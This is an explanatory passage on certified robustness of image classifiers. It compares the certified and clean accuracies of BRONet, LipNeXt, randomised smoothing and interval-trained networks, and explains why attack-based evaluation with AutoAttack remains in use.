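BRONet has 70.6% certified accuracy at 36/255, which appears close to the 73.71% that RobustBench's top network achieves under AutoAttack. BRONet's accuracy is 21.0% under an L-infinity attack at 8/255.

An L2 certificate on CIFAR-10 needs a radius of about 1.74 to cover an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Salman and colleagues certified up to 25% accuracy at a radius of 1.75, so their result implies an L-infinity guarantee at that budget. This certified accuracy is about ten points lower than that of networks trained with interval bounds.

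### The best certificates and the continued use of attacks

These are the highest certified accuracies that Hu and colleagues list for BRONet and LipNeXt at an L2 radius of 36/255:

| Network | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet (2025) | 87.2% | 78.3% | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 92.7% | 81.7% | 57.0% | 41.2% |

Every network except the LipNeXt one for ImageNet was trained partly on synthetic images. Much of the improvement seems to come from network size. The LipNeXt networks have 512 million weights for CIFAR-10 and 2 billion for ImageNet, compared with 68 and 86 million for BRONet. At about the same size and without extra data, LipNeXt leads on CIFAR-10 by only 0.6 points.

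At larger radii, Lipschitz-constrained networks still trail older results from randomised smoothing. LipNeXt has 22.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1, where Cohen and colleagues reported 37% in 2019. However, LipNeXt's certificate takes only one pass through the network and has no sampling error.

For L-infinity perturbations of 8/255, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the undisputed leaders on CIFAR-10, ahead of interval training for ReLU networks. At 2/255, the BRONet paper lists 62.7% certified accuracy and 79.8% clean accuracy for STAPS, an interval-based method.

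Attack-based scores remain in use mainly because the networks that do best under attack have no useful certificates. At 8/255, RobustBench's top network has an accuracy under AutoAttack about twice the certified accuracy of the interval-trained networks. Its true robust accuracy could be lower, but to bring it down to the certified figure, an attack would have to cause errors on more than half of the images the network still classifies correctly under AutoAttack. Someone choosing between the two kinds of network has to weigh a much higher estimate against a lower accuracy that is guaranteed.

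Researchers can also run attacks on almost any network, whereas an efficient certificate usually requires a special architecture or training, or thousands of noisy copies of each input. A low certified score for a network trained with a penalty such as CURE or LLR might reflect only a loose bound, so researchers still need attacks to estimate the network's robustness.
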